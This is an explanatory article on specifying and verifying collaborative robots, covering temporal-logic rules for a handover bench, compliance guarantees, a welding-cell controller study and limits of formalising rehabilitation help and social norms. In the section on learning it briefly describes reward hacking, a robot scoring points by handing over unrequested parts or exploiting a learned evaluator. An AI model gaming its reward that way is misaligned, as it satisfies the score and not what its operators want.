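# Specifying the behaviour of robots that work with people when the specification is incomplete and changes during learning

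## Specifications, robots and the people they work with

Human-robot collaboration is work that a person and a robot do together, in the same place and towards the same goal. A robot may hand parts to a worker, carry a heavy panel with a builder, help someone put on a coat, or support a patient who is learning to walk again. Engineers describe what such a robot should and should not do, and then try to show that it behaves that way. A specification is a description precise enough to judge the robot's behaviour against. When a robot works beside people and learns from them, engineers can rarely complete its specification beforehand and often have to change it once the robot is at work.

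*The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) distinguishes three degrees of closeness in shared work. In coexistence, people and robots use the same space without interfering with each other, as when robots move goods through a warehouse where people pack. In cooperation, each partner has a defined role and they take turns handling an object, as on a production line. In collaboration, they share information and decisions and depend on each other throughout, as when they hand over objects or carry goods together. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, add the rehabilitation robot, which has to keep a patient upright but otherwise not interfere, because too much help undermines the therapy. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, include help with dressing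 and moving about, and a mobility device for disabled children, who need different help as they grow.

Industrial robots have mostly avoided these situations. Their makers and owners keep people safe chiefly by physical separation or by limits on speed and force, as Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) note in *Coverage-Driven Verification*. When a robot is fenced off, a rule that cuts the power if the gate opens covers most of what concerns people. That rule is useless at a shared bench, where the person is supposed to be within reach. Many newer machines still work behind barriers. In July 2026 Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* described humanoids from the Oregon company Agility working inside a Plexiglas cage in a car-parts factory. The label "collaborative" is therefore not very informative when applied to a machine alone. ISO 10218-2:2025, an international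 safety standard for industrial robots, does not use the term "collaborative robot", according to Packaging News' *What's in a name?*, because the adjective describes the application. The same arm needs a different specification behind a fence in one plant than beside a worker in another.

### From a wish to a specification

A requirement is what people want from a system, whether or not anyone has written it precisely. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of how a requirement differs from a specification. BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body, passes a person the pieces of a table they are assembling together. One requirement is, "If the human is ready, the robot shall hand over the object." Nobody can check a run of the robot against that sentence without knowing what "ready" means. Webster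 and colleagues defined it by three sensor conditions, which the robot has to evaluate within a time limit: the person's head points towards the object, the person's hand is on it, and the robot's fingers register a pull.

Anyone can now judge whether a run meets the specification, but the specification differs a little from the original requirement because it describes what the robot can measure rather than whether the worker is ready. A worker who is ready but glances at the clock counts as not ready. Sensors also err, so the robot may misread a worker who meets all three conditions.

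The specification is evaluated on a trace, the record of one run as a sequence of observed states or events. The usual way to write a trace is to fix a list of atomic propositions, simple statements that are true or false at any moment, and note which are true at each step.

### Three rules for a shared bench

Suppose that a worker assembles machines at a bench and a robot arm fetches parts from a rack and hands them over. Both can reach one area of the bench top, the shared zone. Six atomic propositions are enough to describe a handover:

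- `request`: the worker asks for a part
- `hand`: a hand of the worker is in the shared zone
- `stopped`: the arm has stopped (the gripper may still open or close)
- `holds`: the worker has hold of the part that the robot offers
- `release`: the gripper opens and lets go of the part
- `delivery`: the worker receives the part

Rules about such propositions need a way to express order and time. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds a few operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (⇒). *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) defines these operators over an infinite sequence of states. `G p` ("always p") is true at a given step if p holds at that step and every later one. `F p` ("eventually p") is true if p holds at that step or some later one. `p U q` ("p until q") is true at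 step i if q holds at some step j, no earlier than i, and p holds at every step from i up to but not including j. "Until" is the basic operator, since `F p` abbreviates `true U p` and `G p` abbreviates `¬F ¬p`.

The bench has three rules.

| Rule | In words | In LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | Whenever a hand is in the shared zone, the arm has stopped. | `G(hand ⇒ stopped)` |
| Release rule | The robot releases the part only once the worker holds it. | `G(release ⇒ holds)` |
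| Delivery rule | Every request eventually leads to a delivery. | `G(request ⇒ F delivery)` |

Each formula is stricter or looser than the sentence it translates. The stopping rule requires the arm to be already stopped in the state in which the hand appears, so a robot that begins to brake when it sees the hand violates the rule. The delivery rule follows a common request-and-response pattern, which Webster and colleagues also use for their "ready" requirement. The formula does not count requests or deliveries, so if the worker asks for three parts and then receives one, that delivery satisfies the rule for all three requests. It also does not specify which part the worker wanted.

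It would be a mistake to write the release rule as `¬release U holds` (no release until the worker holds the part), although this looks like the more natural translation. "Until" is strong in LTL, as Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) point out in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, which means that its second half has to come true at some point. If the worker asks for a part but leaves and never takes it, a robot that correctly keeps hold of the part would violate the formula. The formula also places no condition on anything after the worker first takes hold, so it doesn't cover later handovers.

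### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, and a liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned these phrases into definitions. They treat a property P as a set of infinite runs, those that satisfy it. P is a safety property if every run outside P goes wrong at an identifiable point: after some finite number of steps, no continuation can bring the run back into P. P is a liveness property if no finite beginning is ever hopeless, so that every one of them has some continuation that lies in P. In symbols, where σ is an infinite run, σᵢ its first i states, α any finite beginning and β any infinite continuation:

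- Safety: for every σ ∉ P there is an i such that, for all β, σᵢβ ∉ P.
- Liveness: for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

The stopping rule and the release rule are safety properties. Once the arm has moved with a hand in the zone, nothing it does later can undo the violation. The delivery rule is a liveness property, because the part may still come however long the worker has waited. A useful specification needs both kinds of property, because an unplugged robot never breaks the stopping or release rule but also never delivers a part.

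Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They give "until" as an example of a property that is neither kind alone. The rejected formula `¬release U holds` splits into a safety half (no release before the worker takes hold) and a liveness half (the worker eventually takes hold), and the robot cannot bring about the liveness half.

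### Two runs, step by step

LTL formulas describe infinite runs, but a shift at the bench is finite. Alpern and Schneider's convention extends a run that has ended by repeating its last state for ever. The following run complies with all three rules.

| Step | What happens | True propositions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The worker asks for a bracket; the arm is at rest. | `request`, `stopped` |
| 1 | The arm picks up the bracket at the rack. | none |
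| 2 | The arm carries the bracket into the shared zone. | none |
| 3 | The arm stops and holds the bracket out. | `stopped` |
| 4 | The worker reaches in and takes hold of it. | `hand`, `stopped`, `holds` |
| 5 | The gripper opens and the worker has the bracket. | `hand`, `stopped`, `holds`, `release`, `delivery` |
| 6 | The worker's hand leaves the zone; the run ends. | `stopped` |

The run satisfies the stopping rule because the arm has stopped at steps 4 and 5, the only steps where `hand` is true. At every other step the rule holds automatically, since an "if … then" with a false condition counts as true. The run satisfies the release rule because the gripper opens only at step 5, where `holds` is true. The only request comes at step 0, and the delivery follows at step 5. Repeating step 6 for ever adds no hand, release or new request.

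In the next run the worker reaches into the zone early, for a screwdriver.

| Step | What happens | True propositions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The worker asks for a bracket; the arm is at rest. | `request`, `stopped` | nothing decided |
| 1 | The arm picks up the bracket at the rack. | none | nothing decided |
| 2 | The arm moves into the zone as the worker reaches for the screwdriver. | `hand` | stopping rule violated |
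| 3 | The arm stops. | `hand`, `stopped` | no change |
| 4 | The robot takes the nearby hand for a grasp and opens the gripper; the bracket falls. | `hand`, `stopped`, `release` | release rule violated |
| 5 | The worker's hand leaves the zone; the run ends. | `stopped` | delivery rule violated, because the run is over |

An observer at step 5 who doesn't know that the run is about to end cannot yet report a violation of the delivery rule, because the arm might go back for another bracket. Amjad and colleagues work with a version of LTL for such observers, in which a formula is true after a finite stretch if every continuation satisfies it, false if none does, and undecided otherwise. Under this version, an observer can report a breach of the other two rules, the stopping rule and the release rule, as soon as it happens. No finite stretch confirms any of the three rules, even in the compliant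 run, since a hand might enter at step 7 while the arm moves. Testers therefore choose a cutoff. In their simulations of the BERT 2 handover, Araiza-Illan and colleagues take "always" to mean "until the end of this simulation run".

### Deadlines and margins

"Eventually" also sets no deadline, so a robot could satisfy the delivery rule by bringing a bracket months late. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, applies to measured signals such as distance and speed, and puts time bounds on the operators. With request and delivery recorded as signals, the rule can become `G(request ⇒ F[0,60] delivery)`, which requires a delivery within sixty seconds of every request. The deadline makes the rule a safety property. Once sixty seconds have passed after a request with no bracket, nothing later in the run can satisfy the rule, and an observer can report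 the violation immediately.

STL also gives a satisfaction margin, called robustness in the literature. The margin is positive when a run complies and negative when it does not, and its size grows with the run's distance from the boundary between the two. Suppose the rule is that the arm always stays at least 10 cm from the worker's face, and four measurements give distances of 42, 25, 13 and 30 cm. The margins are then 32, 15, 3 and 20 cm. Tumova and colleagues take the smallest value over time for "always", here 3 cm, and the largest for "eventually". If the closest approach had been 8 cm, the margin would have been −2 cm. An engineer would worry about a run with a margin of 3 cm but not one with a margin of 30 cm, although both comply.

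When a rule combines quantities with different units, the size of its margin depends on how the engineer scales them, although its sign does not. For example, Webster and colleagues require the robot's hand to move slower than 250 mm/s whenever the robot is within 10 cm of the person. Under the standard definitions, the margin of this rule at any moment is the larger of two numbers, one in centimetres and one in millimetres per second.

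### How robots learn

An engineer can program the arm's behaviour by hand, but robots increasingly learn part of it. They learn a policy, the rule by which the robot chooses its next action from what it senses. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that learned policies are typically deep neural networks, which are hard to interpret. People can shape a policy by giving demonstrations, for instance by guiding the arm through a handover, and training the policy to imitate the demonstrations. They can also write a reward, a formula that scores what the robot does, and let the robot find high-scoring actions by trial and error. A worker can also correct the robot on the job by pushing the arm lower, or instruct it in words. The survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) reports growing interest in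 letting operators instruct and correct robots directly, because conventional programming takes so much labour.

All of these convey something about what people want, but they are not a specification. A demonstration shows what one worker did on one occasion, but not which details mattered. A reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. An arm that scores a point for each delivered part might learn to keep handing brackets to a worker who has not asked for them, and none of the three bench rules forbids this.

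### Where the question came from

Two research communities had each worked on half of this problem. Specialists in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, had mostly studied the robot and its physical surroundings. Specialists in human-robot interaction had built computational models of people but seldom offered guarantees. Rachid Alami, Kerstin Eder, Guy Hoffman and Hadas Kress-Gazit brought the two groups together for a week in February 2019 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Their announcement, *Verification and Synthesis of Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), argues that a human partner is more than a part of the robot's environment, because people have their own intentions and beliefs. It also asks what guarantees, if any, are possible when a person is involved.

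The article by Kress-Gazit and colleagues came out of that week. It circulated from 2020 and appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021. They found very few formal specifications in research on human-robot interaction, and singled out three difficulties: designing useful specifications, coping with people who adapt to the robot, and coping with how much people differ.

In September 2021 the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme of UK Research and Innovation, a public research funder, held a workshop on specification, and Eder again helped write up the results. The roadmap by Abeywickrama and colleagues lists ten challenges for autonomous systems in general, from drones to hospital software. One is how to evolve specifications as requirements, surroundings and people's trust in a system change during its lifetime. Another is that every specification is incomplete. Abeywickrama and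 colleagues argue that the harm this does depends on what the specification is for. A rough description lets people explore a design with little effort, but when someone uses it to prove a property, the missing parts can make the result wrong. They deliberately postponed the formal treatment until researchers better understand what a trustworthy system has to do.

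## What a compliance guarantee claims, and why it needs a precise specification

A compliance guarantee is a justified claim that all behaviours of a modelled system, or a stated share of them, satisfy a specification under stated assumptions. The assumptions are conditions on the person or the surroundings that must be true for the guarantee to hold. A guarantee depends on a model, a specification and a set of assumptions, and engineers can get any of these wrong.

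Let M be the set of traces that the model can produce, A the set of traces on which the assumptions hold, and S the set of traces that satisfy the specification. The guarantee claims that

M ∩ A ⊆ S

A compliance guarantee is a claim that every trace the model can produce under the assumptions satisfies the specification. A weaker, probabilistic guarantee is a claim that a run satisfies the specification with at least a stated probability, such as 0.99. It uses a model that assigns a probability to each possible outcome of an action.

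An engineer could prove the stopping rule at the shared bench, `G(hand ⇒ stopped)`, as follows. A sensor monitors a strip 30 cm wide around the shared zone. In the engineer's model, the arm stops within 0.2 seconds of a hand entering the strip and stays stopped until the hand has left both the strip and the zone. The engineer also assumes that no hand moves faster than one metre per second. A hand then needs at least 0.3 seconds to cross the strip, so the arm has been stopped for at least 0.1 seconds when the hand reaches the zone. This proof covers every run of the model, whatever its length, without anyone having to examine individual runs.

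Suppose the arm hits the worker anyway. The model may be wrong if the real arm needs 0.4 seconds to stop with a heavy casting in the gripper. The assumption may be wrong if the worker grabs at a falling screwdriver at two metres per second and crosses the strip in 0.15 seconds. That run lies outside A, so the guarantee never covered it. Or the specification may be wrong. If the worker leans in to read a label and the arm hits their head, the run still complies, because the stopping rule covers only hands. The proof contains no mistake in any of these cases. The engineer has to measure the braking again with heavy parts in the first case, widen the strip in the second, and rewrite the rule in the third.

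Kress-Gazit and colleagues consider it unrealistic to verify a complete human-robot system, because physical systems and people are too uncertain. They see having to write down assumptions as a benefit in itself. Written assumptions show the limits of a guarantee and help engineers design a robot that fails gracefully when a person violates an assumption.

Assumptions can also be too strong. If the engineer assumes that no hand ever enters the strip, no run in M ∩ A has a hand there, and the stopping rule holds even for an arm without brakes. Logicians call such a guarantee vacuous. A sensible check is whether the model can still reach the dangerous situation under its assumptions.

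### Verification and validation

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether the specification captures what people want. A computer can verify a system on its own because M, A and S are all formal objects, but it cannot validate a specification without people because a requirement may exist only in their heads.

Engineers can validate a specification by looking for traces that it allows but the people concerned reject, or that it forbids but they accept. The stopping rule is too loose because it allows the trace in which the worker's head is bruised, which the worker rejects. The rule is also too strict. Suppose the worker rests a hand in the shared zone while the arm picks up a part at the rack, two metres away. Few workers would object, but the rule forbids this because `stopped` applies to the arm wherever it is.

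Verification can reveal such disagreements. A verification tool would report the run with the arm at the rack as a counterexample, a trace that violates the specification. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that engineers may respond to a counterexample by refining either the design or the specification. Here they could make the arm freeze at the rack, or apply the rule only when the arm is near the zone. The counterexample does not show which change is right, so the engineers have to decide. They also have to validate the model and the assumptions, for example by measuring how fast the arm brakes and how fast people reach.

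### Four ways to gain confidence

Kress-Gazit and colleagues sort the available techniques into synthesis, formal verification at design time, runtime monitoring and testing, in decreasing order of exhaustiveness.

Synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a specification, the assumptions, and a model of what the robot and its surroundings can do. One common method treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings make a move, such as putting a hand in the zone, and the controller responds. For a safety property, the algorithm starts with all states that do not violate the property. It then removes each state in which the surroundings can force the game out of the remaining set, whatever the controller does, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the starting state remains, any controller that stays within the set complies; otherwise, no controller can comply. At the bench,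 an algorithm without any assumption about hands would discard every state in which the arm moves, since a hand might appear at that moment, and the resulting controller would never move the arm.

Formal verification at design time checks a finished design, again as a model, and shows either that every behaviour complies or that a particular one does not. In model checking, the tool first turns the specification into an automaton, a machine that reads a trace step by step and keeps track of what the specification still requires. The automaton for the stopping rule needs only two states, "no violation so far" and "violated". The model checker then visits every reachable pair of a model state and an automaton state. If it reaches "violated", the path to that state is the counterexample. If it runs out of new pairs without reaching "violated", the rule holds on all runs, including infinite ones.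 For the delivery rule, `G(request ⇒ F delivery)`, it looks for a loop that the robot could repeat for ever with a request still open. Theorem proving, the other main approach, derives the property from axioms by rules of logic.

Runtime monitoring needs no model. It checks the trace of the running robot against the specification, and its conclusions cover only that run so far. A monitor does not change the robot's design, so it cannot prevent the first violation of a safety property, but it can shut the robot down or switch it to a safer mode afterwards.

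Testing requires the real robot or a simulation of it, a set of situations, and some way of judging the outcome, often the same monitors. The results apply only to the situations tested. To decide when they have done enough, testers measure coverage, the share of relevant situations they have tested. They can also deliberately search for violations, which is called falsification. Manganaris and colleagues consider falsification weaker than verification because, although it is effective at finding faults, a search that finds none does not prove that there are none.

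Exhaustive techniques need simple models because each added detail multiplies the number of states. The six propositions of the bench example allow at most 64 combinations. If the model also records the gripper's position to the nearest centimetre, in a space of 100 by 100 by 50 cm, the number rises to 32 million. Recording the position of the worker's hand in the same way raises it to 16 trillion. An engineer who wants to cover every state therefore has to omit some details, which may include the weight of the casting. A simulator computes one state after another along a single run, so it can include weight, friction and sensor noise, but it covers only the runs that someone starts. The choice of logic matters too. Tumova and colleagues note that verification and synthesis problems are generally decidable for LTL but generally undecidable for STL, so no algorithm can settle every STL case.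 Kress-Gazit and colleagues conclude that engineers need to combine techniques.

### The argument for precision

All four techniques start from a specification, or at least from some way of judging a run. The reason lies in what a guarantee is:

1. A guarantee covers behaviours that nobody has inspected.
2. For such a behaviour, something other than inspection has to settle whether it complies.
3. A vague requirement leaves this unsettled for some behaviours.
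4. So a guarantee over all behaviours needs a specification precise enough to settle each of them.

The first premise separates a guarantee from a record of past performance. If a supervisor had already watched every handover the robot will ever make, the supervisor's approval would be enough, but a guarantee would have nothing left to cover. The second premise follows from the meaning of "every". A claim that all uninspected behaviours comply applies to each one, and it is neither true nor false of a behaviour if the specification doesn't settle whether that behaviour complies.

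The third premise needs a qualification, because an engineer can sometimes guarantee a vague requirement by proving that the robot follows a precise rule strict enough to avoid the disputed cases. For example, if a robot must not crowd a worker, reasonable people will disagree about an arm that stops 40 cm away, but nobody will say that an arm two metres away crowds anyone. A proof that the arm always stays at least two metres away therefore shows that the robot meets the requirement on every reading of it. This works well for a robot behind a fence but fails at a shared bench, where a robot that hands over parts has to work at the distances people disagree about.

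A specification can be precise without being detailed. The three bench rules are precise because each trace either satisfies them or does not. They do not specify the arm's path, so a direct path and a roundabout one can both comply.

### Objections

A statistical guarantee seems not to require a precise specification, because the engineer doesn't have to write a formula. Suppose an engineer picks 299 handovers at random and asks an experienced worker whether each was acceptable. If the worker accepts them all, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of handovers picked in the same way are unacceptable. If 1% or more were unacceptable, the chance of 299 acceptable handovers in a row would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%.

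A guarantee does not always need a formula, as the objection says, but it does need consistent judgements of what is acceptable. If the same worker, shown the same recordings a week later, would reject nine of them, then "fewer than 1% are unacceptable" has no definite meaning. The method also becomes impractical for rare events. To claim a failure rate below one in a million, the engineer would need about three million handovers without a failure, and someone would have to judge each one. Statistical model checking, which Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention as a use for runtime monitors, replaces this manual judging with automatic checks of many sampled runs, but the monitor needs a formal specification.

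Someone might instead train a neural network on the worker's verdicts and use it to evaluate all further runs. If its weights are fixed, the network always gives the same verdict on the same trace, so it meets the demand for precision. But it is hard to validate. A reader can see that `G(hand ⇒ stopped)` leaves out heads, but can't find such an omission by reading a million weights. Manganaris and colleagues list poor performance in unfamiliar situations and vulnerability to manipulated inputs among the known weaknesses of learned policies built from deep networks, and a deep network used for evaluation is likely to share them. If the robot then learns from the network's verdicts, training will tend to find behaviours that the network wrongly accepts. Proofs about large networks are also difficult. A learned evaluator may still be the best option for a quality that nobody knows how to specify,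 such as whether a handover feels rushed. A guarantee based on one should claim only that the network accepts the robot's behaviour, since people may not.

The last objection is that precision can do harm, because a proof of the wrong formula looks exactly like a proof of the right one, and people may watch a robot less carefully once they have a proof. This is true, but precision can still be necessary for a strong guarantee without being sufficient for a good one. A precise rule also has the advantage that a single trace can show it is wrong, as the bruised head does with the stopping rule, whereas the author of "the robot shall be careful" can always say that it meant something else. This helps only if someone looks for such traces. A factory that proves a formula and skips validation may well be worse off than one with a vague rule and an attentive supervisor.

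### A safety controller for a welding cell

*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) applied synthesis to a manufacturing cell at a British company. *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) improved the method and tested a controller in simulation. *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot* (Stefanakos, Calinescu and Douthwaite, 2022) synthesised a controller for a mobile robot working alongside an operator in a prototype cell.

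In the British cell, an operator passes workpieces across a shared workbench to a fixed robot arm, which takes them to a spot welder and back. A light barrier monitors the bench, and a laser range finder monitors the area around the welder. Either can trigger an emergency stop when a person comes too close. The researchers wanted a controller that uses a milder response when that is enough and restarts the work automatically when that is safe.

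They began with three kinds of accident: a hard collision with the arm, a lighter touch by the arm, and a burn from welding sparks. They then listed four situations that could lead to one of these accidents and specified a required response to each. The responses draw on the safety modes in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots.

| Hazard | Required response in the 2022 version |
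|---|---|
| The operator and the arm use the bench at the same time. | The arm takes a suitable measure, such as a monitored stop, in which it keeps its power but does not move. |
| The operator reaches into the bench area while the arm is elsewhere. | The arm limits its power and force if it brings a workpiece to the bench. |
| The operator enters the guarded area while the arm or the welder is active. | The welder switches off, the arm adjusts its speed to its distance from the operator, and a signal tells the operator to leave. |
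| The operator is close to the welding spot while the arm and the welder are working. | The welder switches off and the arm makes a monitored stop. |

In each case the work should resume after the operator has left, in the last case after a reset.

The model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. The states record the operator's position very coarsely: at a table, at the shared bench, in the cell or at the welding spot. Each hazard has a phase, which can be inactive, active, mitigated or accident.

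Gleirscher and Calinescu put three kinds of error into the model. The range finder fails in 5% of cases when the operator enters the cell. There is a 10% chance that the operator enters while knowing that the machines are running. If the controller misses the hazard at the welder or reacts too late, there is a 20% chance of an accident. They could not collect data from an industrial application and describe these probabilities as best guesses.

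In many states, the model allows several actions without specifying which one is taken. A policy here is a rule that chooses one in each of these states, so it determines the operator's actions as well as the controller's. The program YAP generates the possible responses to each hazard. PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, then searches for a policy that scores well on goals such as productivity.

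They check two groups of properties. The first requires that in the model a hazard can occur but is not inevitable, and that the work can reach the end of a cycle without getting stuck earlier. If no hazard could occur, the safety results would be vacuous. The second group requires the controller to detect a hazard, deal with it and let the work resume. It also includes `P>p [G ¬mishap]`, which requires the probability that no accident ever happens to exceed a bound p.

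One of the printed formulas is precise but does not express the intended property. Gleirscher and Calinescu describe the property as immediate detection of the hazard on all paths, and write it as `AF(ζ → AX f)`. Here ζ means that the sensor reports the hazard, f that the controller has registered it, `A` "on every path", `F` "eventually" and `X` "at the next step". The formula therefore requires only that the part in brackets is true at some moment on every path. That part is already true at the start, because the cell is off and the sensor reports nothing, so a controller that never reacts would satisfy the formula. The corresponding formula in the 2022 paper begins with `AG`, "always on every path", and gives the controller a limited number of steps to react.

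To measure safety, the researchers take each hazardous state in which no accident has happened yet and compute the probability of `¬mishap W safe` from that state. This formula means that no accident happens before the process reaches a safe state. `W` is the weak form of "until", so the formula also holds if the process never reaches a safe state, as long as no accident ever happens. They report the lowest, average and highest probability over these states.

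Gleirscher and Calinescu built seven models by adding one hazard or accident at a time. The smallest has 322 states and the largest 21,965, and each search for a policy took less than a minute. The results depended heavily on what the search rewarded. When it rewarded only the controller's actions, six of the seven policies led from every hazardous state to safety without an accident. When it rewarded productivity, only three policies did. Under the other four, at least one hazardous state was certain to lead to an accident.

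Even the good results are weaker than they look, because the search also chose the operator's actions. Gleirscher and Calinescu state that a verified policy is safe relative to the decisions it contains for the surroundings, and that the guarantee assumes these decisions. It therefore does not cover everything an operator might do.

The 2022 version reduces this dependence. Where the model leaves a choice to the operator, every available action is equally likely. With three hazards in the model, the average probability of avoiding an accident was 87% without a safety controller and 97% with one. The lowest probability was 63% in both cases, so even with the controller, at least one hazardous state had a 37% chance of an accident. The average weights all hazardous states equally, however often the cell enters them, so it is not the probability that a shift passes without an accident.

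Gleirscher and colleagues also scored different controllers for productivity and risk. A controller that shuts off the power at every hazard scored 37 for productivity and 0 for risk. The most productive controllers scored 51 and 68. Without any safety controller, the scores were 64 and 291. Engineers estimated the weights behind these scores, so the order of the controllers is more reliable than the size of the differences between them.

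The 2022 guarantee is thus a statement about a model with one operator and three hazards. In this model the selected controllers never leave the process stuck before the end of a cycle, and the process with a controller gets from a hazardous state to a safe one without an accident with an average probability of about 97%. The guarantee assumes that:

- only one person is in the cell;
- this person is trained, does not act maliciously, and chooses among the available actions with equal probability;
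- the sensors place the person correctly in one of the four positions, apart from the failures in the model;
- the controller gets a turn after every physical action, before anyone else acts;
- the estimated probabilities and weights are roughly right.

Engineers who use the method also have to check that the controller it returns meets their original specification. Gleirscher and colleagues warn that if no controller satisfies all the constraints, the search program evoChecker relaxes them and returns a controller that satisfies the weaker ones.

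A proof about the model does not cover the program that would run in the factory. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore translated the controller into code and tested it in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell. The pandemic limited their access to the laboratory, and they did not test the controller on the physical machines. In each of 100 runs, the simulated operator reached across the bench and then walked to the welder, with randomly chosen waiting times. The controller detected and handled every hazard. By the same calculation as for the 299 handovers, the failure rate for runs of this kind is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

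They also tried a situation that breaks the first assumption, with one operator reaching across the bench while another walked to the welder. The model contained a rule that the hazards at the bench and the welder cannot occur together, which is reasonable for a single person. The controller reacted correctly to the operator at the bench but did not register the one at the welder, and the welder stayed on with that person next to it.

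## Why good collaboration is hard to write down

The researchers listed a collision, a touch and a burn as the accidents for the welding cell. These are physical events, and a formula can describe them using only positions, speeds, forces and the state of the machines. But Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that the physical state does not capture other requirements, such as not helping a person too much or keeping to social norms. They add that people have to perceive the robot as safe, and that some failures matter far more than others.

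Limits on distance, speed and contact force are the easy case. Let d be the distance between the arm and the worker, v the speed of the arm and f the force of any contact:

`G(d < 10 cm ⇒ v < 250 mm/s) ∧ G(f ≤ f_max)`

The first half is the speed rule from the BERT 2 handover. Safety standards for robots give figures for limits like f_max. People may dispute the numbers, but once they agree on them, a sensor reading shows whether the robot stayed within them.

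### Helping without over-helping

A rehabilitation robot has to keep a patient upright without taking over the effort of walking. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DRBA*, describe a wheeled robot that follows a walking patient, with a jointed arm around the patient's pelvis. The arm normally moves freely. Two sensors measure how much body weight the patient puts on it through a safety belt. If the force on either side rises by more than a threshold ε₁ within a short time window, the controller registers a sideways fall. If the two increases add up to more than ε₂, it registers a downward fall. In both cases brakes lock the arm, and the patient presses a button to release it after regaining balance.

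Written as a formula, the rule is `G(lock ⇔ fall)`, which means the brakes engage if and only if the controller registers a fall. Suppose the window is half a second, ε₂ is 100 newtons, and a tired patient sinks slowly into the belt, adding 40 newtons every second. The force rises by only 20 newtons per window, so the controller registers stable walking. After ten seconds the belt carries 400 newtons, the weight of about 40 kg. The run still satisfies the rule, although the robot is doing much of the patient's work.

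An engineer could cap the total force, but the right cap depends on how much the patient could have carried alone. One patient may need all 400 newtons of support, while another receiving the same support has stopped trying. The formula would have to include the patient's ability and effort, as well as what would have happened without help. No trace records what would have happened, because that run never took place. Wang and colleagues leave the judgement to people, who tune the thresholds to the patient's abilities and the intensity of the exercise. *A Two Degrees-of-Freedom Floor-Based Robot for Transfer and Rehabilitation Applications* (2025) similarly ties the robot's mode to the patient's mobility. For patients who can stand up unaided, the robot gives no help within the workspace and acts only to catch them if they fall.

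Patients also respond to help by doing less. *Review on Patient-Cooperative Control Strategies for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* describes this "slacking" as learning to supply only as much force as the task needs while the machine does most of the work. A controller that helps more whenever the patient's hand strays from its path hides this slacking, because the hand stays on the path however little the patient does.

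Kim, Moon and Choi (2026), in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy*, estimate the patient's effort separately, as the part of the patient's force that points along the path. Their controller sets one gain for the robot's help and another for the patient's contribution. In one experiment, they gave three controllers the same artificial signal, with the force along the path cut to 45%. Their controller estimated the human contribution at 0.282, while two conventional controllers estimated it at 0.595 and 0.535, so theirs detected the drop in effort more clearly. Because the signal was artificial, the experiment cannot show whether real patients would try harder.

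Force is also an imperfect measure of effort. A very weak patient may try as hard as possible and barely push. *Adjusting Assistance Commensurates with Patient Effort During Robot-Assisted Upper Limb Training*, a report on a single patient, warns that effort may not be visible from outside and recommends measuring it, for example with a rating scale. The benefit of therapy is even harder to put into a formula. Nine elderly patients took longer steps and walked faster with Wang and colleagues' robot than with a therapist's help, but these were immediate effects. Data from one session cannot show whether the robot helps people recover over months.

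### Being seen to be safe

People trust a robot to act safely only if they can see that it does, a point Abeywickrama and colleagues also stress. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest that making safety visible may require a large safety margin. One possible specification for the bench is `G(busy ⇒ d ≥ 50 cm)`, which requires the arm to stay at least half a metre from the worker whenever the worker is busy with something else.

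Suppose the arm swings towards the worker's face at full speed and stops 51 cm away. This run satisfies the formula, even though the worker ducks. The same formula forbids an arm that moves slowly at 40 cm, in full view, along a path the worker has watched all morning. To get both cases right, the formula would have to account for what the worker can see, what the worker expects the arm to do next, and how sure the worker is that it will stop. A camera can detect a flinch, but only after the robot has frightened the worker.

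Making the robot slower is not a general remedy either. Disney Research's *Fast Handovers with a Robot Character* describes a robot that can match and exceed human speed when it hands over objects, but people in the user study preferred timing at the human level. Although the study concerned the perceived quality of the interaction rather than safety alone, it suggests that people judge a robot's movements against what they expect from another person.

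### Social norms and their exceptions

Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention the norm of not interrupting a speaker, which might be written as `G(person_speaks ⇒ ¬robot_speaks)`. Under this formula, the robot may not warn a worker who is chatting with a colleague while reaching for a hot casting. An exception for danwould fix this case, but the robot would still have to stay silent if the colleague talked for ten minutes while the worker waited for its answer. The formula would have to include who is talking to whom, whether they have finished, and what is important enough to justify an interruption.

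Rules written for people rely on their readers to fill in the gaps. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite the British Highway Code, which asks drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left as soon as they can "but do not cut in". Learner drivers spend much of their training on special cases like this.

Researchers have developed rule languages in which exceptions are part of the grammar. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses one called SLEEC, after the five kinds of norm in the title. A rule has the form "when this happens, do that within a given time", with optional "unless" clauses after it. In the paper's example, a robot helps a person with mild impairments at home. If it finds the person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent,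 in which case it must not call during that time. Another rule requires it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

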